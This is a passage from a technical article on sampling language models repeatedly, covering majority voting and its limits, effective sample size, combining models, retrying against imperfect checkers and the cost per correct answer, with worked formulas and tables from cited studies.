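where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this share the modal ceiling. It caps large votes. A small vote can occasionally score higher, because it still returns the right answer now and then on tasks where the modal answer is wrong.

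Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.35 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.40. The other 0.25 is spread over stray answers that never repeat. The last column of the table shows how often a vote is right, with ties broken at random. The middle column shows the same thing with the two main probabilities swapped, so that the right answer has 0.40 and the wrong one 0.35.

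| Number of votes | Right answer 0.40, main wrong answer 0.35 | Right answer 0.35, main wrong answer 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 3 | 45% | 37% |
| 7 | 56% | 44% |
| 25 | 61% | 39% |
| 101 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,001 | 97% | 3% |

In the middle column, voting works even though the right answer has a probability below one half. In the last column, accuracy rises at first because voting eliminates the stray answers, which rarely get a second vote. After that, only the two main answers can still win, and more votes favour the wrong one. Voting on this task therefore appears to help when tested with seven votes but to hurt when tested with 101.

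Both columns settle slowly because the lead is only 5 points. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a bound on the vote's error that shrinks exponentially with the number of votes times the square of the lead, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the votes needed. Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler guide, on the order of $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$ votes, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. This measures how many answers share most of the probability but doesn't account for the lead. It gives about 3.5 for both columns, where even 101 votes leave the outcome uncertain.

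### How often the modal answer is wrong

Bay and Yearick measured the limit using a published set of answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. About 27% of single answers were right. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The vote therefore missed a right answer the model had found on 43% of the problems.

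Voting still added 18 points to single-call accuracy. The right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's correct answers came from problems where the right answer was the most common but not a majority. Average accuracy also flattened out instead of falling, so despite the paper's title, this experiment shows a limit to the gains from voting, not an overall loss.

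The gap is smaller for a more capable model on easier problems. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B answered 77% of problems correctly with a single sample and 87% with a vote, while coverage reached 100% within 10,000 samples. For the 70B version, the figures were 93%, 97% and 100%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows losses on individual questions more clearly, using 64 answers to each of the 198 graduate science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Even so, average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

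The averages rose because the gains were larger than the losses. If the right answer isn't the most likely one, its probability is at most one half, so voting can lower accuracy on any question by at most 50 points. If the right answer has a 10% chance, the loss is at most 10 points. But if the right answer is the most likely one at 30%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 70 points. The largest losses in the experiment were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70, respectively. Llama's results are less informative because its accuracy started barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

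One remedy is to vote only when voting is likely to help, and Bahuguna tested whether agreement among answers could identify those questions. The rule was to take eight answers, accept the most common one if at least six agreed, and otherwise vote over 64. It used 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64 for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama, but accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on these questions, since even when at least three quarters of a model's samples agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

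The model's confidence in the option letter it picked didn't help either. Qwen's confidence was close to its maximum when it wrote the letter, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. Bahuguna suggests that the preceding reasoning had already determined the answer, so confidence in the letter couldn't be used to tell which line of reasoning was right.

### The effective number of samples

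Repeated answers also tell a tester less about a model's accuracy than their number suggests. Score the answers 1 or 0 as before. Let $\bar p$ be the average accuracy and $r$ the correlation between two answers to the same problem, when the problem is picked at random. Each score has variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and each pair of scores has covariance $r\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Among $n$ answers to one problem there are $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the variance of their average is

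$$\frac{n\,\bar p(1-\bar p)+n(n-1)\,r\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n^2}=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent answers would have variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation $r$ of 0.1, ten answers are worth 5.3 independent ones and a thousand are worth 9.9. The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 10 here. Survey statisticians use the same formula for interviews with several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike.

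In Bay and Yearick's tests, almost all of the correlation between repeated answers came from differences in difficulty between problems. If a model gets a randomly chosen problem wrong, the problem is probably hard, so a second attempt is likely to fail too. For any given problem, repeated runs are nearly independent. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two sets of mathematics problems. Ten thousand answers to one problem therefore gave about as much information about a model's accuracy on problems of that kind as two independent answers would, and a tester would learn more by adding problems.

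This limit applies when a tester treats the benchmark as a sample from a wider population of problems. If the tester only wants the average accuracy on the benchmark itself and runs every problem in it, repeated runs keep reducing the error.

Bay and Yearick stress that the formula's limit applies to estimating benchmark accuracy, not to voting. In their data, Llama 3.2 1B had a correlation of about 0.40 on MATH-500, which capped the effective number of samples at 2.5, yet the vote improved until about the 64th sample. It stopped improving because the most common answers to the remaining problems were wrong.

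The two limits are easy to confuse. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, gave GPT-4o mini 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems. A single call scored 64.1%, a vote over 7 answers 64.0% and a vote over 17 answers 63.9%. Shu calls this result consistent with the limit on the effective number of samples. More likely, the model was mostly right or mostly wrong on each problem, which left the vote little to correct. Only 59 of 570 seven-answer votes were decided by a single vote. The main analysis also treats all wrong answers as one, so a right answer with the most votes still loses if it has less than half of them.

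### Voting with stronger models

PaLM got almost half of the GSM8K problems wrong on a single call, so voting had many errors to correct. Later models make far fewer errors. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 with one answer per problem. Voting over three samples raised this to 99.2%, and fifteen samples raised it to 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens as a single answer. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

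Loo concludes that voting should be kept for problems that a model can't solve reliably in one attempt. That is reasonable advice, but the evidence is limited. Flash-Lite's gain of 0.4 points on 250 questions is a single question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 1.6 points is at most eight problems, but that is four fifths of its errors, which could justify the extra samples where mistakes have serious consequences.

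Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes this to extra samples adding noise to problems that the model already solves. In a plain vote, however, extra samples make the right answer more likely to win when it is already the most common one. Loo instead had a second model read all the solutions and pick the most consistent answer, so the drop may come from that model's mistakes or from chance.

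In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a plain vote over eight samples gave a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time on problems that the model mostly got right. The study covers 74,944 answers to 1,171 problems. Its main comparison uses Qwen3 8B and 32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so any change comes from the reasoning and not from a different model.

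Voting depends on wrong answers being scattered, so Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n_a$ of the $n$ wrong answers are the particular answer $a$, the chance that two of them match is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the wrong answers 14, 14, 14, 9 and 26, this is 6/20, or 30%. The table gives the average over problems with at least two wrong answers. The first three rows are competition mathematics with open answers, while GPQA Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten.

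| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. When Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the difference remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. This restriction addresses the possibility that the problems a reasoning model still gets wrong are the ones that tend to produce a particular mistake.

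This ought to make voting less useful, since a repeated mistake is harder to outvote. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, so a repeated mistake could decide the vote on far fewer problems.

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one added 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Althoubi therefore does not claim that reasoning makes voting measurably less effective. In the most direct test, on problems where only a minority of the samples were right, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but a difference of that size could be chance (p =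 0.10).

Weighting votes by confidence worked no better than it had for PaLM. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after a correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time.

### Mixing different models

If one model keeps repeating a mistake, a different model might not share it. Suppose two models each give the right answer with probability 0.35. The first gives the wrong answer X with probability 0.45, the second gives a different wrong answer, Y, with probability 0.45, and the rest of their answers are scattered. Voting with either model alone converges on its most common wrong answer. But if the user pools equal numbers of votes from both, the right answer gets 35% of the total and X and Y get about 22.5% each, so the right answer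 wins. Voting across paraphrases relies on the same effect within one model.

*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called ModelSwitch on this idea. With two models and a budget of 16 samples, the stronger model answers eight times. If all eight answers agree, the program returns that answer. Otherwise the second model also answers eight times, and the program takes a weighted vote over all 16. A model gets more weight if its answers agree with one another and if it has a better record. In an unweighted vote, stopping early would lose nothing, because the second model's eight votes could at most produce a tie.

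ModelSwitch scored 79.7% on the mathematics benchmark MathBench using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Voting over 16 samples from a single model scored 75.3% with Gemini and 72.7% with GPT-4o mini. Early stopping reduced the number of samples by an average of 34% across six benchmarks. With Claude 3 Haiku added, ModelSwitch scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 53% for the best single model. That comparison favors ModelSwitch because it could use 15 samples and the single model only one. These are all older models, and more accurate models may gain less from being combined.

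A panel of newer models did much worse in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth

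$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

Part of that correlation again comes from some items being hard for every model, so the panel's accuracy is more direct evidence. The panel got 72.0% right, while its best member got 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes scored about 94%. On three other tasks, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a user would need an answer key to identify that member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, though some of those verdicts may be defensible because the researcher deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagree.

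The two studies used different kinds of task. The judges chose from at most three labels, so those that erred often gave the same wrong one. Wrong answers to mathematical problems can vary more. Chen and colleagues also compared ModelSwitch mainly with votes by its members, whereas Kohli compared the panel with its best member's single answer.

Picking models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base model, but also when they are more accurate. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

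The quality of the added model also matters. Shu replaced one of GPT-4o mini's seven votes with a verdict from the more accurate DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised accuracy by 24.2 points on problems where a single vote decided the outcome. Replacing one of DeepSeek's votes with a verdict from GPT-4o mini lowered it by 11.2 points. When the votes went to particular answers, as they would in practice, that loss shrank to 0.9 points, which could be chance.

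*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote did worse than the trio's best member by an average of 2 points on easier benchmarks and 10 on a harder one, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been chance.

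A vote can only return an answer that at least one model gave. On 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems, all 67 models in Chen's largest pool were wrong, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Multiple-choice tests can hide this limit because a large pool is likely to include a lucky guess. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one model was right, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of the benchmark's questions, every model was wrong on ten of them. A buyer who has graded questions can count how many of them every model gets wrong before paying for a mix of models.

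## Retrying until an answer passes a check

If a user can check answers, retrying can help even when the right answer isn't the most common one. How much it helps depends on how often the model answers correctly and how often the checker is wrong.

### Retrying with a perfect checker

If a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the chance of success within $k$ tries at a task equals the task's coverage, $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the single-call accuracy. When $p$ is 30%, that chance is 66% within three tries and 97% within ten. The average number of tries needed is $1/p$, or 3.3.

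Progress is slower across a set of tasks of varying difficulty, because the hard ones use up most of the tries. Suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 50%. If every task instead had a success rate of 50%, ten tries would all fail only 0.1% of the time. With the even spread, the chance that $k$ tries all fail averages $1/(k+1)$, which is 9% after ten tries.

Bay and Yearick show that the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ tries tends to shrink as a power law, $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is smaller if more tasks have success rates near zero. In the example, $\alpha$ is 1, so doubling the tries roughly halves the unsolved share. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving it would take four times as many tries. Tasks with a success rate of exactly zero remain unsolved after any number of tries.

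*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B succeeded on an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts per problem would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### How far coverage has grown

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of retrying. It used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one try per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single try.

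Retrying helped some of the weakest models but not others. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 tries.

In these experiments, the tests that selected a solution also graded it, so a wrong solution that passed counted as a success. A developer fixing a new bug also wouldn't have tests like those in SWE-bench, which come from the fix the project eventually adopted.

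Later measurements use much stronger models and harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) covers 290 mathematics problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on them 32 times and had 16 runs from ChatGPT Agent, which could also search the web.

| Tries per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
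| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling added less than the one before. For GPT-5, the first added 5.4 points and the last added 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten of the problems that GPT-5 had never solved and tried each another 100 times, and every try failed. The success rates could still be above zero, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail 132 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. But there would have been little reason to pay for more tries.

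The ceiling reflected GPT-5's limits, since a newer model exceeded it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the same 290 problems, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 tries. On a separate set of harder problems, the standard GPT-5.4 solved 38% at least once in ten runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro matched that without the extra runs.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

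Few users have a perfect checker. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer and also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Each try then has three possible results. With probability $p$ the checker accepts a right answer, with probability $(1-p)f$ it accepts a wrong one, and otherwise the user tries again. Among accepted answers, the share that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula, because every rejection returns the user to the same starting point. More tries only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. With $s=p+(1-p)f$ as the chance that it accepts a given answer, Iyengar gives the probability of ending up with a right answer within $k$ tries as

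$$\frac{p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^k\right]$$

If a model answers correctly 30% of the time ($p = 0.3$) and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers ($f = 0.1$), the chance of getting a correct answer that passes the check is 30% after one try, 73% after five and 80% after ten, and it never exceeds 81%. A single call to a model with 90% accuracy is therefore better than unlimited tries with the weaker model. To reach 90%, the weaker model would need a checker that accepts fewer than about 4.8% of wrong answers.

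The table shows this ceiling for other combinations.

| Wrong answers accepted | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 30% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 10% | 53% | 81% | 94% |
| 30% | 27% | 59% | 83% |

A weak model needs a much better checker than a strong model does, because it submits more wrong answers for each right one. If the model can't solve the task at all, every answer that passes is wrong.

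Checkers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the benchmark's own tests, and for 35 problems at least one correct solution failed. Some problems allowed several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that tests taken from software projects can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change.

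If a checker never accepts wrong answers, rejecting some right ones mostly just means more tries. If it does accept some wrong answers, rejecting right ones also lowers the ceiling. In the example above, rejecting half of the right answers would lower the ceiling from 81% to 68%. Strict checking also hurts when there is no second try. Iyengar found that an agent with one attempt at each software issue solved 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% after a language model filtered out the patches it flagged as doubtful.

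Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could give different results on the same code. Retrying against such a test makes a wrong solution more likely to pass by chance, although removing those issues hardly changed the study's results.

### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python exercises. Other researchers had added many more tests to both, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The paper used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the answer key. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false acceptance.

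The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Cohere's Command models and several older ones. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families.

In a typical false acceptance, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, but one program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Incorrect programs that passed the tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

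From these measurements, the researchers worked out which models could ever catch up with GPT-4o. No budget lets a weak model match one call to a strong model if

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{right}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{right} \mid \text{passed})$$

The right-hand side is the weak model's accuracy when it can retry until an answer passes. Even with these retries, several of the models were less accurate than a single call to GPT-4o. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of this shortfall. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those tasks.

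Iyengar measures $f$, the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because a strong model's mistakes are subtler and harder to catch, but there are far fewer of them. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87% of the time, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's. Because $f$ rises with stronger models, a user who changes models can't assume that the old checker will catch the same share of mistakes.

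### How many tries are worth making

A program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore scored each task as 1 if the accepted program was correct, a negative value if it was wrong, and 0 if no program passed the check. They did not penalize the computation used. For each limit on the number of tries, up to 200, they shuffled the recorded programs 1,000 times and averaged the score.

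With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best number of tries was zero.

A short calculation gives the break-even point. If a false acceptance costs $c$ times as much as a right answer is worth, another try pays off on average only if $p > c(1-p)f$. This is the same as requiring

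$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f} > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

At a penalty of 4, at least 80% of accepted answers must be right for retrying to break even. The model with $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$ is just above that threshold, at 81%. If $p$ fell to 0.2 on a harder task, the share would be 71% and each try would lose value on average.

This calculation gives the same result at every try on a single task, so the reason for a user to stop after five is that tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass within the first few tries. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and the model's accepted answers to hard tasks are more often wrong.

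Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The checker accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The following figures use those values.

| Try | Tasks still open | Share of open tasks that are hard | Share of newly accepted answers that are wrong |
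|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | over 99% | 62% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after the second try, because most answers accepted after that are wrong. If a wrong answer does two or four times as much harm, it is best to stop after the first try, and if it does ten times as much, it is best not to try at all.

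Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked this pattern by hand in *Mining or Synthesis?*, using a newer model, Qwen3 8B. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. Three mathematicians with doctorates then graded 300 accepted solutions without knowing how many tries the problem had needed. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong when the first two tries included both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% when the first acceptance came on the third or fourth try, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth.

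Each figure comes from 100 solutions, so the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is probably real. The graders also checked the reasoning, and many of the solutions they rejected had reached the expected answer through faulty steps, so someone who needs only the final number would count fewer failures. Two language models graded larger samples and found the same upward trend, but with much lower rates, from 7% to 13% for one and 12% to 24% for the other.

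### How far the results apply today

The models that Stroebl and colleagues tested are old, and current ones solve most HumanEval exercises on the first try. The formula for the ceiling still applies to newer models, but the advice to stop within five tries depends on the models, the tests and the penalty. Even in the original data, false acceptances rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so their best number of tries was much higher when penalties were low. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

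They also note that they studied only programming, that other prompts might produce fewer false acceptances, and that some models may have seen the exercises during training. They didn't try revising a program after it passed, or deliberately varying the attempts. People wrote the tests, and a language model might write worse ones.

Even with newer models, work that passes tests may not be acceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches written by people and by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that about half of the AI patches that passed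 the tests would not have been merged.

Some of these failed to fix the issue or broke something else, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback. How many wrong answers a checker accepts therefore depends on the user's standard. A test suite that is nearly perfect for someone who needs to run a script once may be far too lenient for someone who has to maintain the code for years.

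### Building a better checker

When the checker limits what retrying can achieve, the obvious response is to improve the checker. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that does this by combining many weak checkers. Weaver uses 33 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some are judges prompted to assess an answer, and others are reward models trained to score answers.

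A plain average of their verdicts works badly because some are much more accurate than others. Weighting them properly would normally require thousands of graded answers. Weaver instead estimates each model's accuracy from how often it agrees with the rest. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right, $a_i$ the share of right answers that checker $i$ accepts, and $b_i$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If two checkers make their mistakes independently, they both accept an answer with probability

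$$\pi\,a_i a_j + (1-\pi)\,b_i b_j$$

Counting how often two checkers accept the same answer doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Weaver estimates $\pi$ from a graded sample of about 1% of the questions. The 33 checkers form hundreds of pairs, enough to solve for every $a_i$ and $b_i$. Weaver also converts all scores to yes or no and drops the least useful checkers.

The estimates determine how much each verdict counts. Approval from a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds that an answer is right. Approval from a checker that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones raises the odds by only a fifth. Weaver combines the verdicts this way and returns the answer with the highest probability of being right.

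The table shows results for 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The average also includes two broader sets of exam questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |
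| One answer from o3-mini | 94.4% | 74.0% | 86.7% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between taking the first answer and selecting one with a perfect checker, and it raised an ordinary model to the level of o3-mini, a reasoning model. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' condition, because a better checker raises the weak model's accuracy among accepted answers. Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate the checkers' combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation for checking by over 99.9%.

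The gains may be smaller elsewhere. The method assumes that checkers err independently, but Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using nine randomly chosen judges instead of one barely changed the results there, because wrong answers gained approval along with right ones. On GPQA, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and the extra judges improved results by up to 4.8 points.

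Weaver's published scores also failed to transfer reliably in Iyengar's tests. Picking the top-scoring answer reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on a larger set of GPQA questions, where a single judge did better. The answers came from a slightly older Llama model, which may account for part of the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they grouped the questions by the ratio of right to wrong answers, which a user without an answer key couldn't do.

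Without a good checker, generating more answers can do little to improve accuracy. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 answers per problem raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9% on a hard problem set, but accuracy with a trained checker only went from 37.9% to 38.0%.

### Proof assistants

The ceiling disappears if $f$ is zero. A proof assistant such as Lean comes very close, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Any model with some chance of finding a proof will eventually produce one that passes, and the user can rely on that proof however many attempts failed first. Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, with repeated attempts, could solve more competition problems translated into Lean than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt at each.

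Proof assistants can also check answers that nobody knows in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget.

Lean checks a proof against the statement it receives, but that statement may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. If somebody leaves out a condition when translating a problem into Lean, a model may prove an easier theorem, and more attempts make this more likely. A person therefore has to check the translation, but only once per problem, whereas a human reviewer of ordinary answers has to check every attempt.

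## What repeated querying costs

When a person has to check every attempt, the checking can cost more than the model does. Let $c$ be the price of one call, $v$ the cost of one check and $p$ the single-call accuracy. The user pays for one try and, with probability $1-p$, is then back at the start. The average number of tries $N$ therefore satisfies $N=1+(1-p)N$, which gives $N=1/p$ and

$$\text{average cost per success}=\frac{c+v}{p}$$

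If a call costs 5 cents, a check costs 20 cents and the model is right 30% of the time, each success costs an average of 83 cents. A checker that also accepts 10% of wrong answers ends the search after an average of 2.7 tries instead of 3.3, but 19% of the accepted answers are then wrong. The cost per right answer is still 83 cents, before counting any harm from the wrong ones.

Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, used the same formula for models that grade software tests. They ran 20 model set-ups on 100 test scripts, five times each, and retried whenever a call timed out or the output broke the required format. The least reliable set-up, the open model GPT-OSS 20B at high reasoning effort, passed on the first try 85.4% of the time. It needed 1.17 tries on average, as the formula predicts, and retries raised its cost from $0.53 to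 $0.63 per 1,000 evaluations. This check covered only the format, and the model's scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 19 points out of 100.

### Why averages mislead

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, it needs two tries per task on average. If it has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, its average accuracy is still 50%, but it needs 5.6 tries on average, because the easy tasks take 1.1 and the hard ones take 10. The expected number of tries is the average of $1/p$ over tasks, where $p$ is the chance of solving a task, and this is at least as large as one divided by the average of $p$.

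Huang and colleagues' results include a small example of this. GPT-5 Nano at high effort passed the format check 91% of the time, so it would be expected to need an average of 1.10 tries, but it needed 1.19. Its pass rate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the five runs, so one bad run probably accounted for most of the extra calls.

A cap on retries limits the damage. With at most $K$ tries, the chance of success on a task is $1-(1-p)^K$ and the average number of tries is

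$$\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

If all tasks are equally hard, capping the number of tries leaves some tasks unsolved but doesn't change the cost per success. The expected number of tries per task, divided by the chance of success within the cap, is still $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that a single try succeeds. If some tasks are harder than others, the cap saves money on the hard ones.

| Most tries allowed per task | Solved, every task at 50% | Tries per solved task | Solved, half at 90% and half at 10% | Tries per solved task |
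|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.0 | 59% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 94% | 2.0 | 67% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 83% | 4.6 |
| No cap | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 5.6 |

The average cost per solved task is a poor guide to where to set the cap, because it can stay below the value of a solved task even when later tries lose money. Suppose each try on the uneven tasks costs 25 cents and a solved task is worth a dollar. Nine out of ten tasks that fail once are hard ones, so a second try succeeds only 18% of the time and costs $1.39 per success. The buyer should therefore stop after one try, even though a solved task costs only 85 cents on average with a cap of four.

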